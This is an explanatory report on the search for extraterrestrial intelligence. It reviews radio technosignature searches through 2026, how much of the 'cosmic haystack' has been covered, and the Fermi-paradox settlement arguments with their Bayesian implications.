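With the uniform prior, finding nothing around a thousand stars makes an empty galaxy a thousand times more probable, but it should still leave us almost certain that there are others. With the log-uniform priors, the same result shifts most of the probability on values of f above about one in 1,000 to all the lower values. Most values between 10⁻¹¹ and one in 1,000 would still give the galaxy many civilizations, up to 100 million of them. Even finding nothing around a million stars would not move the probability of an empty galaxy across 50% with either log-uniform prior. A search could distinguish between civilizations being rare and our being alone only if it were likely to detect a single civilization anywhere in the galaxy.

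## How much has been searched

Radio astronomers have listened to a small part of the sky, at some frequencies, for short periods. Their estimates of how much they have searched can differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on which signals they count.

### One search, step by step

K2-18b is a planet 124 light-years away that may have an ocean beneath a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. In late 2023, Tremblay, Chaudhary and colleagues listened for radio signals from it with the Very Large Array in New Mexico and the MeerKAT array in South Africa (*A Narrowband Technosignature Search Toward the Hycean Candidate K2-18b*, 2026).

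An array combines the signals from many dishes to form beams, each most sensitive to a chosen point in the sky. The team aimed one beam at K2-18b and others at stars in the same field of view. Computers split the incoming radio waves into channels one or two hertz wide, because no known natural source emits in such a narrow band. The frequency of a real signal should drift as Earth and the other planet move, much as a siren changes pitch when an ambulance passes. The software therefore tried many drift rates and recorded a "hit" whenever a signal was at least ten times the noise level.

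Three 10-minute observations between 5 and 7.2 gigahertz (GHz) produced almost ten million hits, which the team reduced in steps.

| Step | Hits left |
|---|---|
| All hits | 9,920,694 |
| Remove frequencies with known human transmissions | 237,333 |
| Remove signals that do not drift or that drift too fast | 31,517 |
| Remove signals that are too weak or too strong | 19,816 |
| Keep only hits in the beam aimed at K2-18b | 4,911 |
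| Remove hits that match one in another beam | 768 |
| Remove hits that recur unchanged on another day | 86 |
| Inspect the rest by eye | 0 |

A nearby transmitter usually appears in several beams at once, while a signal from K2-18b should appear in only one. Because the planet moves, the signal's frequency and drift rate should also be different a week later. Most of the remaining 86 hits lay close together near 6.6 GHz and did not appear in every antenna, so the team attributed them to interference or faulty equipment. The search produced 21.4 million hits across all frequency bands and no candidates.

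Each of these steps can also discard a real signal. The team removed every hit more than 100 times as strong as the noise, because over 90% of the very strong hits in a sample came from the equipment. MeerKAT could detect a transmitter at K2-18b with an EIRP as low as 1.1 to 1.6 trillion watts, but this cutoff removed anything above about 10 trillion. The MeerKAT result therefore rules out transmitters only across about a tenfold range of power. The team kept the original data in case somebody finds a better way to recognize the equipment faults.

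According to Astronomy's *No signs of technology on exoplanet K2-18 b* (2026), the telescopes observed the system for 33 days, the length of the planet's year. But the sessions that Tremblay and colleagues list add up to about 2.4 hours, spread over 12 weeks. Such a short observing time matters little for detecting a transmitter that is always on, but makes it much easier to miss one that is usually off.

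### From a glass of water to a hot tub

A signal can come from any direction and distance, at any frequency and strength. It may be a pure tone or cover millions of hertz, and it may be continuous or repeat once a year. Its waves can also vibrate in different directions, called polarizations, and the sender can vary the signal to carry information in ways that search software does not recognize. Astronomers call all these combinations the cosmic haystack, and the share they have examined is the haystack fraction.

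In 2010, Jill Tarter and colleagues used a search space with nine dimensions: three for position, two for polarization, and one each for time, frequency, sensitivity and modulation. According to *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023), they compared the amount searched in the first 50 years to 1.6 cups of water from Earth's oceans, though other accounts say a drinking glass. Finding no fish in that much seawater would not show that the oceans have none.

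In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) published a calculation that others could repeat. They left out modulation and set explicit bounds on each of the other eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Signals included |
|---|---|
| Strength | EIRP of at least 10¹³ watts, about that of Arecibo's radar |
| Distance | Up to 10 kiloparsecs (33,000 light-years), roughly as far as the center of the galaxy |
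| Direction (two dimensions) | The whole sky |
| Frequency | 10 megahertz (MHz) to 115 GHz |
| Width of the signal | Up to 20 MHz |
| Repetition | From continuous to once a year |
| Polarization | Any |

Together, the large radio searches they considered had covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this haystack. The same fraction of the water in Earth's oceans is about 8,000 liters, enough to fill a large hot tub. Two surveys with the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia took only a few hours but account for 83% of the total, because that telescope sees a very large area of sky at once.

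The estimate rose from 1.6 cups to 8,000 liters in eight years, a factor of about 20,000. Astronomers carried out many new searches in that time, but Wright and colleagues also defined the haystack differently, so the increase does not measure progress.

Wright and colleagues also considered what the first large survey by Breakthrough Listen, which covered 692 nearby stars, had ruled out. They calculated that the survey could have detected a beacon 2.7 parsecs away if it continuously sent one megawatt in all directions. But the survey examined so little of the sky that space could be full of such beacons, just 0.27 parsecs (0.9 light-years) apart, without astronomers having noticed one.

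The figure of 2.7 parsecs appears to be a mistake. At the survey's stated sensitivity, a megawatt beacon would be undetectable beyond about 0.02 parsecs, which is much closer than the nearest star. The distance between beacons could then be as little as a few hundred times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The correction strengthens the argument, since the survey could not have detected a megawatt beacon at any of its 692 stars.

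### The searches up to 2026

Since 2018, astronomers have searched many more stars. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) summarizes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that uses the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 14 years of recordings from Arecibo. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results of a search with the Allen Telescope Array in California.

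The table compares these searches with the K2-18b search and Breakthrough Listen's first survey. The weakest transmitter a search could detect is often compared with Arecibo's radar, although estimates of the radar's EIRP range from 1 × 10¹³ to 2.2 × 10¹³ watts. The distance for SETI@home was calculated for this report from its published sensitivity.

| Search | Targets | Frequencies | Weakest detectable transmitter (EIRP) | Result |
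|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Listen, first survey | 692 nearby stars | 1.1–1.9 GHz | 5 × 10¹² W at the target stars | No signal |
| UCLA, 2016–2025 | 70,857 stars | 1.15–1.73 GHz | 2.2 × 10¹³ W at 415 light-years | 106 million hits, all from human technology |
| SETI@home, 2006–2020 | Most of the quarter of the sky visible from Arecibo | A 2.5 MHz band around 1.42 GHz | 2.2 × 10¹³ W at about 260 light-years, for the narrowest signals | 92 candidates chosen for a second look, none confirmed |
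| Anti-solar point, 2023 pilot | A short strip of sky | 1.06–2.38 GHz | 2 × 10¹³ W at 44 to 124 light-years | 1.9 million hits, no candidate |
| K2-18b, 2023 | One planetary system | 0.54–9.8 GHz, with gaps | 1.1 × 10¹² to 2.3 × 10¹³ W at 124 light-years | 21.4 million hits, no candidate |

The UCLA project aimed at only 151 targets, but its beam also covered the stars around and behind them. Margot concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that the search could detect. At that distance, the transmitter would need an EIRP above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 2,000 times Arecibo's, and would have to transmit continuously. If the rest of the galaxy's 100 billion stars are similar, up to 6.3 million of them could have such a transmitter.

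Volunteers' home computers running SETI@home flagged about 12 billion brief signals. Anderson and colleagues grouped these into 20 million candidates that might each come from a single source, ranked them, and examined about 1,000 by eye. They had enough time on China's FAST telescope to check 92 candidates, and had observed 80 of them when they wrote their paper. Korpela told Supercluster that he had not heard from his Chinese colleagues, which meant there was nothing significant to report.

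Other astronomers decided where Arecibo pointed, and the telescope usually moved too quickly for SETI@home to detect the narrowest signals. The project reached its best sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky it covered. It could detect signals about a thousand hertz wide across all the sky it covered, but only if they were about 11,000 times as powerful as the weakest signals it could detect at its best sensitivity. An Arecibo-strength transmitter sending such a wide signal would have to be within 2.5 light-years to be detected, which is closer than any star except the Sun.

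The Allen Telescope Array is observing the anti-solar point, the place in the sky directly opposite the Sun, on the guess that someone might expect us to look there. Anyone in that direction can see Earth pass in front of the Sun, which gives both sides an obvious time to send and to listen. Sheikh and colleagues plan to follow the point for 365 nights over about four years, at 2.36 to 3.7 GHz. By their 2026 paper, they had recorded three pilot nights and more than 121 further nights.

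Breakthrough Listen has grown well beyond the 692 stars. In 2020, Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues counted 288,315 stars in its survey, including those that happened to share a field of view with its targets. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2021) set out a plan to search one million nearby stars with MeerKAT. The equipment works alongside other astronomers' observations and can search up to 64 targets in the field of view at once. Ten years after the program began observing, *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026) described the system and its tests, and mentioned the K2-18b campaign as one use. Searches of single systems also continue. *A search for narrowband technosignatures from LTT 3780* (2026) reported another null result, from the Allen Telescope Array and the Very Large Array.

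### How much the software misses

When astronomers publish limits, they often assume that the software finds every signal strong enough to detect. The share it actually finds is called the pipeline efficiency. Astronomers measure it by adding artificial signals to real data and counting how many the software recovers.

Margot's group added 10,000 artificial signals and recovered 94% of them, and 98.7% of those outside the frequencies with dense interference. They then imitated a widely used method that averages 51 successive spectra before searching.

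| Method | Drift rate of the signals | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Up to 8.88 hertz per second | 94% |
| Averaging 51 spectra | 2 hertz per second | 25.3% |
| Averaging 51 spectra | 4 hertz per second | 12.7% |
| Averaging 51 spectra | 8.88 hertz per second | 5.7% |

Averaging loses signals because their frequency drifts while the software is adding up their power. With channels 3 hertz wide, recording 51 spectra takes about 17 seconds. In that time, a signal that drifts by 2 hertz per second crosses 11 channels, and one that drifts by 8.88 hertz per second crosses 50, so little of its power remains in any one channel.

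If a search finds no signals from 692 stars and the software misses nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43% on the share of stars with a detectable transmitter. The limit rises to 1.7% if the software detects only 25.3% of signals, and to 7.6% if it detects only 5.7%. But those low detection rates apply to signals whose frequency drifts quickly. Tremblay and colleagues estimate that, at frequencies below 1.5 GHz, 99% of signals from a planet like K2-18b would drift by no more than about 0.4 hertz per second.

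Margot was comparing the UCLA software with a competing method, but researchers outside UCLA have found related problems. Sheikh and colleagues cite a test of turboSETI, a program developed by Breakthrough Listen, on data from the Green Bank Telescope. When set to report signals at least 10 times as strong as the noise, the program reported only those at least 33 times as strong. A transmitter would then need 3.3 times the stated power to be detected, and the search could detect a transmitter of a given power in only a sixth of the stated volume of space. The pilot search of the anti-solar point used turboSETI, but the full survey uses a newer program that recovers much of the lost sensitivity.

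People can miss signals as well. In the pilot search, about 580,000 hits remained after the software removed exact matches between the two beams. The team looked at roughly 2,100 of them, or 0.4%, relying on automatic rankings to put any real signal near the top. Anderson and colleagues accounted for this step when they estimated SETI@home's sensitivity. They counted an artificial test signal as found only if it ranked among the 1,000 best candidates, and defined the sensitivity as the power at which at least 80% of the test signals ranked that high.

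Gas between the stars makes radio signals vary in strength, and even perfect software cannot recover one that is too weak when it arrives. Away from the plane of the galaxy, a signal at the nominal detection limit has only about a 30% chance of arriving strong enough to detect. Margot calculates that it must be ten times stronger to have a 90% chance.

### Why a haystack fraction is not a detection probability

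The haystack fraction would equal the detection probability if there were exactly one signal, equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack. Astronomers have searched 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the haystack, so they should expect to have found one signal only if about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ were scattered through it at random, or more than a million for every star in the galaxy. But nobody has a reason to think that signals are scattered at random, and much of the haystack is empty space between the stars.

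The 692-star survey covered 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the haystack. Recalculating that figure from Wright and colleagues' formulas shows how much each dimension contributes.

| Dimension | Share covered by the survey |
|---|---|
| Repetition | 1 in 105,000 |
| Distance and strength | 1 in 33,000 |
| Direction | 1 in 3,900 |
| Width of the signal | 1 in 1,400 |
| Frequency | 1 in 140 |

Redefining the haystack can raise the fraction searched by more than 18 orders of magnitude without new observations. The smallest share comes from comparing five minutes of observation with a year, which is reasonable for a signal that repeats once a year, but five minutes is enough to detect a continuous one. If the haystack contained only continuous signals, the fraction would rise to 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. It would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ if those signals also had to fit within one channel, and 8 × 10⁻⁹ if they also had to lie in the band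 that the survey observed. If the haystack included only the 692 stars and transmitters above 5.2 × 10¹² watts, the fraction would be 100%, apart from any signals the software missed.

The measure also doesn't account for how likely a signal is in the places searched. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that their full survey will cover between 5.1 × 10⁻²¹ and 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, or 7 to 41 liters on the ocean scale. Four years of work would add at most about half a percent to the 8,000 liters. But if other civilizations signal to Earth when they see it cross the Sun, this survey could be worth more than all the others. Two large earlier surveys probably spent just 0.0004% of their time on the anti-solar point, and only by chance.

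Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, makes a similar objection to the choice of targets and channels. He argues that a civilization that seriously wanted to make contact would first use large space telescopes to find the planets worth contacting. There are about 200,000 old, single, sunlike stars within 200 parsecs (650 light-years). Zuckerman estimates that 60,000 of them have a potentially habitable planet, then guesses that a tenth of those planets have life and that a tenth of the planets with life have both land and oceans. This leaves 600 targets, including Earth, and the civilization could aim a separate 60-megawatt beam at each.

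A transmitter sending equally in all directions would need about 2 × 10²³ watts, or ten billion Arecibos, to look as bright from Earth as such a beam. Astronomers could notice the signal without using narrow channels. Even spread over the 2 MHz channels of an ordinary sky survey with the Very Large Array, it would be about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. No radio survey has detected an old sunlike star, so one this bright would attract attention immediately.

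Zuckerman concludes that ordinary radio surveys have "probably" covered more of the relevant directions and frequencies within 200 parsecs than all dedicated searches combined. Most of the stars in the dedicated searches are farther away or of the wrong kind. Optical astronomers may have covered even more, since they have recorded stellar spectra for a century. But it is still unclear whether they would have noticed an unexpected line in a spectrum, and Zuckerman suggests interviewing the surviving astronomers to find out.

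Zuckerman estimates that if astronomers had checked all 200,000 comparable stars within 200 parsecs at every plausible wavelength and found nothing, the galaxy could have at most about 100,000 civilizations of this kind. The galaxy has about 20 billion such stars, so 100,000 civilizations would mean about one within 200 parsecs on average. But there would still be a 37% chance of none, so a limit with 95% confidence would be about 300,000. Zuckerman also says it is too early to set a limit from radio surveys, because they cover only frequencies near 1 GHz and from 2 to 4 GHz. The argument does not apply to civilizations that are hiding, uninterested or making only a modest effort.

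### What survives the objections

These objections undermine the haystack fraction as a measure of how likely a search was to succeed, but they do not undermine Wright and colleagues' main conclusion that astronomers have not searched thoroughly enough to call the search a failure. The number of stars observed supports that conclusion without relying on the haystack fraction. The UCLA project covered fewer than one in a million of the galaxy's stars. If 10,000 stars, scattered at random, had transmitters that were always on, in the right band and strong enough for the project to detect, it would have had a 0.7% chance of finding at least one. For someone who started with even odds between that scenario and our being alone, the project's null result would raise the probability that we are alone to only 50.2%.

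Wright and colleagues also point out that a search can succeed without covering the whole haystack. If there are many signals, astronomers could find one after examining a small part of it. Showing that there are none would require searching all of it, which is closer to what the claim that we are alone requires. Even a complete search would cover only certain radio signals. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews many other possible signs of technology, from objects in the solar system to changes in a planet's atmosphere. A species without any technology would leave none of these signs.

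The narrower limits remain useful. A reviewer of an early search for neutrinos from the Sun compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon, and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that even that would teach us something about the moon. Astronomers likewise now know that few of the nearest stars had a continuous, Arecibo-strength beacon pointed at Earth in the observed bands when they looked. The evidence against beacons that are fainter, intermittent or at other frequencies is much weaker.

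## The absence of visitors, settlements and engineered galaxies

The argument behind the 99.6% figure is that if even one civilization had spread through the galaxy, its settlements should have reached the Solar System long ago, and we would not need a telescope to find them. A radio search, by contrast, can succeed only if astronomers look in the right direction, at the right time and at the right frequency.

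### Hart's argument and the time it takes to cross a galaxy

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no beings from outer space on Earth now. He estimated that probes traveling at 10% of light speed would need only 650,000 to 2 million years to spread across the galaxy, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so a civilization with a head start of 1% of that age would have had 100 million years, enough to cross it fifty times even at the slower estimate.

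*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) lists Hart's four categories of possible reply: interstellar travel might be infeasible, aliens might have chosen not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come without our noticing. Hart rejected all four and concluded that there are no aliens. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended the argument by replacing the colonists with smart machines. David Viewing had published a similar argument in the same year as Hart but drew a milder conclusion, that extraterrestrials might exist and that we should look for their probes as well as their signals.

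Some critics argued that a civilization may not have had enough time to settle the galaxy. In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan calculated that a civilization without population growth might need about 10 billion years to fill it, which is as long as the galaxy has existed. But their model treated the stars as stationary. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, replied that stars drift past one another at about 30 kilometers per second, so new stars keep coming within reach of a settled one. They described a civilization that never improves its technology. It and each of its colonies launch one ship every 10,000 years, and no ship can travel farther than 33 light-years. Together they fill the galaxy within a billion years.

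In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) simulated how settlement would spread through 10,000 star systems at a time. They calculated that if the stars stood still and ships had a range of 10 light-years, settlement would spread freely only if at least 38% of systems were worth settling. When the stars move, a shortage of good planets can slow the expansion but cannot stop it, because the fastest stars would carry settlers across the galaxy within 300 million years.

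| Estimate | Assumptions | Time to settle the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Hart | Ships at a tenth of the speed of light | 650,000 to 2 million years |
| Newman and Sagan | No population growth, stars that stay still | About 10 billion years |
| Wright and colleagues | Ships at 30 km/s, one every 10,000 years | 100 million to 1 billion years |
| Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues | Slow ships, moving stars | Up to 300 million years to cross, about 1 billion to fill |

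Lack of time is therefore a weak reply to Hart unless civilizations are recent. Some astronomers have proposed that gamma-ray bursts, which were more common when the galaxy formed stars faster, sterilized large regions too often for any civilization to spread until recently. Wright and colleagues accept that such a change is possible, but otherwise expect that life, if common, arose many billions of years ago.

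### How the 2018 paper reached 99.6%

Sandberg calls the settlement argument the strongest one against aliens in an online FAQ about the paper on aleph.se. It is hard to combine with the Drake equation, however. Wright points out that the equation assumes civilizations stay at home, while the Fermi paradox assumes they spread. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* acknowledges the problem and gives this approximation for the probability that nobody has permanently settled our part of the galaxy:

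E + (1 − E) × α / (α + 1), where E = e^(−(N/L)(T_MW − T))

N/L is the number of new civilizations per year, T_MW is the effective age of the galaxy, T is the time it takes to settle the galaxy, and α is a number between 2 and 3 that depends on the galaxy's shape. E is the probability that no civilization arose early enough to have finished settling the galaxy by now. If a civilization arose every million years over 6 billion years, there would have been about 6,000, and E would be practically zero.

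The rest of the printed formula cannot have produced the published result. It keeps the probability of an empty Solar System from falling below α/(α + 1), which is between 67% and 75%, no matter how many civilizations there have been. An empty Solar System would then be such weak evidence that it could raise the starting probability from 52% to only about 62%, and the mean of N would stay above 20 million. The published values are 99.6% and 0.072. The paper refers to a supplement for alternative models, and the published figures evidently come from a version without this lower limit.

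Using E alone gives results close to those. If 1% of civilizations expand and they have had 6 billion years to start, a new calculation with the paper's ranges gives a 99.5% probability that N is below 1 and a mean N of 0.07. Other combinations of the two numbers give the same result if their product is the same.

The update is so strong because it depends on every civilization that has ever arisen, whereas N includes only those that exist now. If one civilization appears every 10,000 years and each lasts 1,000 years, N is 0.1, so the galaxy is usually empty. But 600,000 civilizations would have arisen over 6 billion years, and the argument requires that none of them left a lasting settlement near us.

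### Whether any civilization would expand

Many proposed answers to Hart describe what aliens are like. They might have no interest in travel, for instance, or prefer to live in computer simulations, or destroy themselves. Hart objected that such an explanation has to hold for every species throughout its history. If the inhabitants of one planet had no wish to travel in 600,000 BC, their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might their neighbors. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy". They add that distance makes uniform behavior even less likely, because settlements many light-years apart could not coordinate and would develop separate cultures.

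Sandberg writes that the update remains massive even if 99% of civilizations stay home. The reconstruction above supports this, as long as civilizations differ from one another independently. Reducing the share that expands from one in 100 to one in 10,000 lowers the probability that N is below 1 only from 99.5% to about 98%, and at one in a million it is still about 88%. A factor of 100 makes little difference because the model's uncertainty about the origin of life has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

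Physical or economic limits could explain the absence of visitors because they might apply to every civilization. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's 2012 estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of the speed of light would need 6,900 zettajoules of energy. That is about six years' output for an imagined civilization of 900 billion people spread throughout its solar system. The researchers call such figures highly speculative, but suggest that the energy needed might be prohibitive everywhere, particularly if most settlements failed.

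Wright and colleagues think the obstacles are matters of will and engineering. They point out that several human spacecraft are leaving the Solar System and will cover the distance to the nearest stars in roughly 100,000 years. Those craft will have stopped working long before then, so they show that objects can cross interstellar space, but not that anyone can found a lasting settlement at the other end. Humans, the only technological species we know of, have not settled another planet. Self-replicating machines would remove the need to carry people, but nobody has built them.

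Civilizations might also expand without wanting stars like ours. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) accepts Hart's premises, including that technological species eventually try to spread, but suggests that they would mainly settle low-mass stars, which live longest. A galaxy-wide civilization could then exist without having settled here. That preference is reasonable for anyone planning far ahead, but Hart's objection, if sound, applies here too, because a single group of settlers with different preferences would be enough to fill the sunlike stars as well.

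### Whether settlements last

A civilization could also spread and then disappear. *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2020) assumes that a civilization and all its colonies share one lifetime, during which they spread outward from the home planet. It equates the probability of contact with the share of the galaxy that civilizations have spread across. With the paper's dimensions for the galactic disk, a civilization expanding at 1% of the speed of light covers about 1/4,000 of the galaxy after 100,000 years and about 1/16 after a million. If settlements usually die out together within a million years, several civilizations could exist at once and probably never reach us.

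Wright and colleagues think a civilization's colonies are unlikely to all die out together. A disaster on Earth could destroy humanity today, but a self-sufficient colony on Mars would survive it, and no war or plague could reach thousands of stars at once. Individual colonies may fail, but expansion continues as long as the average colony founds more than one successor before failing.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues worked out what a galaxy would look like if every settlement eventually died and others could replace it. In the long run, the share of suitable systems that are settled at any time is

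1 − (time between successful launches / lifetime of a settlement)

If settlements last a million years and each founds a new one every 250,000 years, 75% of the suitable systems are settled. If the interval is 900,000 years, only 10% are. When settlements die before founding new ones, the formula gives 0%, but in the simulations some groups of neighboring systems survived by repeatedly resettling one another, with large empty regions around them.

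Earth might lie in one of those empty regions, or it might be between settlements. In one simulation with persistent groups, a typical system had an 89% chance of going a million years without being settled. In another example, where 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, that chance is about 10%. The team concludes that Fact A does not imply an empty galaxy.

These results depend heavily on the period of a million years, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose because it was about as long as their simulations could run. In their formula, the chance of going unsettled falls exponentially with time, so a 10% chance over one million years becomes one in 10 billion over ten million. At that rate, settlers would have come to Earth about 10,000 times since it formed. In the simulation with persistent groups, the 89% chance would fall to 31% over ten million years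 and to about one in 100,000 over a hundred million, if each million years were independent. These simulated galaxies can therefore explain why no settlers are here now, but in most of them settlers would have reached Earth earlier.

Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* (2020) describes such results as mixed news for SETI optimists. The simulations rule out one of the optimists' favorite replies, that the galaxy is too large to settle, but provide another, that a settled galaxy can have gaps.

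### Whether we would notice

The second reply depends on how long traces last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues say that a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no record. They draw on a 2018 study by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank, which found that even an industrial civilization in Earth's deep past would probably have left only unusual chemical or isotopic layers in rock. Geologists have not yet done the experiments needed to tell such layers from natural ones.

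Hart thought it unlikely that anyone would visit without staying, and Wright and colleagues find it hard to imagine how we could miss the remains of a colonized Solar System. That is a fair point about a civilization that mined the asteroids or covered the Moon with buildings, but a weaker one about a civilization that built a few bases or left a probe. People have spread all over Earth, yet someone set down at a random point on its surface would most likely be in open ocean and see no sign of them.

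Astronomers have also searched little of the Solar System for alien probes (Centauri Dreams, 2026), although Ronald Bracewell proposed looking for them in 1960. Researchers are examining Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter images of the Moon with AI models that have already identified debris from human missions. Earlier searches of several Lagrange points, where a probe could observe Earth for a long time, found nothing. Wright points out that an inactive probe could lie under dust or sand.

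Settlers might also have left Earth alone because it had life. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues suggest that a very long-lived civilization might value undisturbed native life, and that expecting it to take over our planet may reflect human tendencies more than alien ones. Like other explanations based on alien behavior, this one would have to hold for everyone who passed. The researchers also mention a version that assumes less, named the Aurora effect after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, in which a planet can be habitable but still useless to settlers whose biology is different.

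A selection effect further complicates the argument. If settlers usually took over habitable planets, intelligent species could evolve only where no settlers had arrived. Wright and colleagues observe that we might then exist only because our galaxy was empty, even if advanced life is common in the universe. By Carter's reasoning, Fact A would still show that nobody had settled this galaxy, but it would not show that civilizations rarely arise, because any species able to ask the question would find its own galaxy unsettled. The 2018 model uses the empty Solar System to lower its estimate of fl everywhere, which raises the probability that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 85%. This increase would lose most of its support if the selection effect applies.

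### What doubt about the argument does to the result

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* distinguishes two ways in which an observation can fail. Individual failures, such as one civilization's choice to stay home, matter little when there are many civilizations. Systematic failures affect all of them at once, for example if settling other stars is impossible. If p is the probability of a systematic failure, the likelihood of seeing nobody becomes

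p + (1 − p) × Pr(no detection, given N)

The resulting credence lies between the prior and the posterior that the argument would give if it were certainly sound. It is tempting to give the prior a weight of p, but Bayes' rule gives it

p / (p + (1 − p)Q)

where Q is the probability that the model gave to seeing nobody if the argument is sound, averaged over all values of N. The published results imply a Q of about 0.45. Runs with N below 10⁻¹⁰ almost never produce settlers, so they keep their full weight, and their share of the total rises from 38% to 85%. The total must therefore have shrunk to 0.38/0.85 of its original size.

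The weight on the prior is larger than p because seeing nobody is some evidence that the argument is unsound. We would be certain to see nobody if the argument were unsound, but the probability would be only 45% if it were sound. Seeing nobody therefore raises a 10% doubt about the argument to 20%. The first row of the table gives the paper's figures, and the other rows are new calculations from its formula.

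| Chance that the argument is unsound | Weight on the prior | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.6% | 85% |
| 1% | 2% | 98.6% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 76% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% | 53% |
| 90% | 95% | 54% | 40% |

An average of the 52% and the 99.6%, weighted only by the chance that the argument fails, would have given 95% in the third row and 76% in the fourth. To remain more than 95% confident that humanity is alone in the galaxy, a person must put the chance that the argument is unsound below about 5%. That is a lot of confidence in a claim about how unknown beings would behave with technology nobody has built.

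Sandberg, Drexler and Ord write that their qualitative conclusions hold unless one gives a very strong prior to systematic failure being likely. This is true if the conclusion is only that we are *probably* alone, since even a 50% probability of systematic failure leaves a 67% probability that we are. But much of that 67% comes from the 52% starting point, so the choice of prior matters again, though the settlement argument had seemed to make it unimportant. If p is the probability of systematic failure, the argument's Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/p. When p is 10%, the factor is below 10, however certain it is that an expanding civilization would have reached us.

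### Looking for settled galaxies from outside

If Hart is right that one expanding civilization fills its galaxy, astronomers can look for filled galaxies elsewhere. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by energy use, with a Type III civilization using about as much as a whole galaxy emits. Whatever such a civilization does with starlight, nearly all of the energy must end up as waste heat, which would make its galaxy unusually bright in the mid-infrared. Because settling a galaxy takes perhaps 100 million years and galaxies are about 10 billion years old, Wright and colleagues expect only about 1% of galaxies with such civilizations to be partly settled and the rest to be full.

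In 2015 Griffith and colleagues reported a search of about 100,000 galaxies using data from the infrared satellite WISE. According to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, none had a Type III civilization using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight, and only a small subset was consistent with more than 50%. By the rule of three, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies like these have a civilization above the 85% threshold.

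How much this rules out depends on how much energy a settled galaxy is expected to use. Before the survey, Wright and colleagues had argued that a species using more than a few percent of the available energy would noticeably change its galaxy's infrared light. But ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so moderate infrared brightness alone is not evidence of a civilization. Even a civilization that used 30% of its galaxy's starlight would fall below both thresholds. Wright and colleagues also acknowledge that if only civilizations that use little energy last, a survey would have to be extremely sensitive to find them.

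Such a survey could not detect settlement alone. Humanity generates roughly 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off 4 × 10²⁶. If every one of 100 billion stars in a galaxy had a civilization like ours, their combined waste heat would be about 0.25% of the output of a single sunlike star. The survey therefore tests whether civilizations rebuild galaxies, and assuming that they do is a much stronger assumption than Hart's.

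Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the survey for a separate update, assuming a 50% chance that Type III civilizations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one. This raised the probability that N is below 1 from 52% to 66%. The printed formula leaves out N, so taken literally it would not favor a small N over a large one. They seem to have intended to raise the chance of failure to the power of N times the number of galaxies, which gives about 67%.

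This result depends mostly on the 50% chance that Type III civilizations are possible. If they are impossible, we are certain to find none, so a crowded universe keeps at least half of its original weight and the 52% cannot rise above about 68%. In his FAQ, Sandberg instead describes the assumption as about half of civilizations wanting to rebuild their galaxies. If each decided independently, 100,000 galaxies with one civilization each would produce about 500 Type III civilizations on average, and finding none would make it practically certain that N is below 1. Reading the 50% as the share of civilizations that want to rebuild, rather than the chance that rebuilding is possible, raises the answer from 66% to nearly 100%.

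Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, uses radio observations to limit how many galaxies could have so many transmitters, or such powerful ones, that their combined broadcasts would make the whole galaxy a bright radio source. Astronomers have counted radio sources at each level of brightness, and a large population of artificial ones would add a bump to those counts. Lacki also uses distant galaxies that happened to lie in the background of searches aimed at nearby stars. This gives stronger limits, but mostly over a limited range of power and at the frequencies those searches covered.

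Lacki concludes that Type III radio populations are rarer than one per 10¹⁷ stars, or about one in a million large galaxies. The 2018 paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* uses a round figure of 10 billion galaxies in the observable universe, which would still allow up to 10,000 such populations. The limits are weaker if the broadcasts come from a few extremely rare galaxies. Lacki also assumes that civilizations do not migrate between galaxies. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that if they can, their absence from our galaxy would be evidence about a much larger region.

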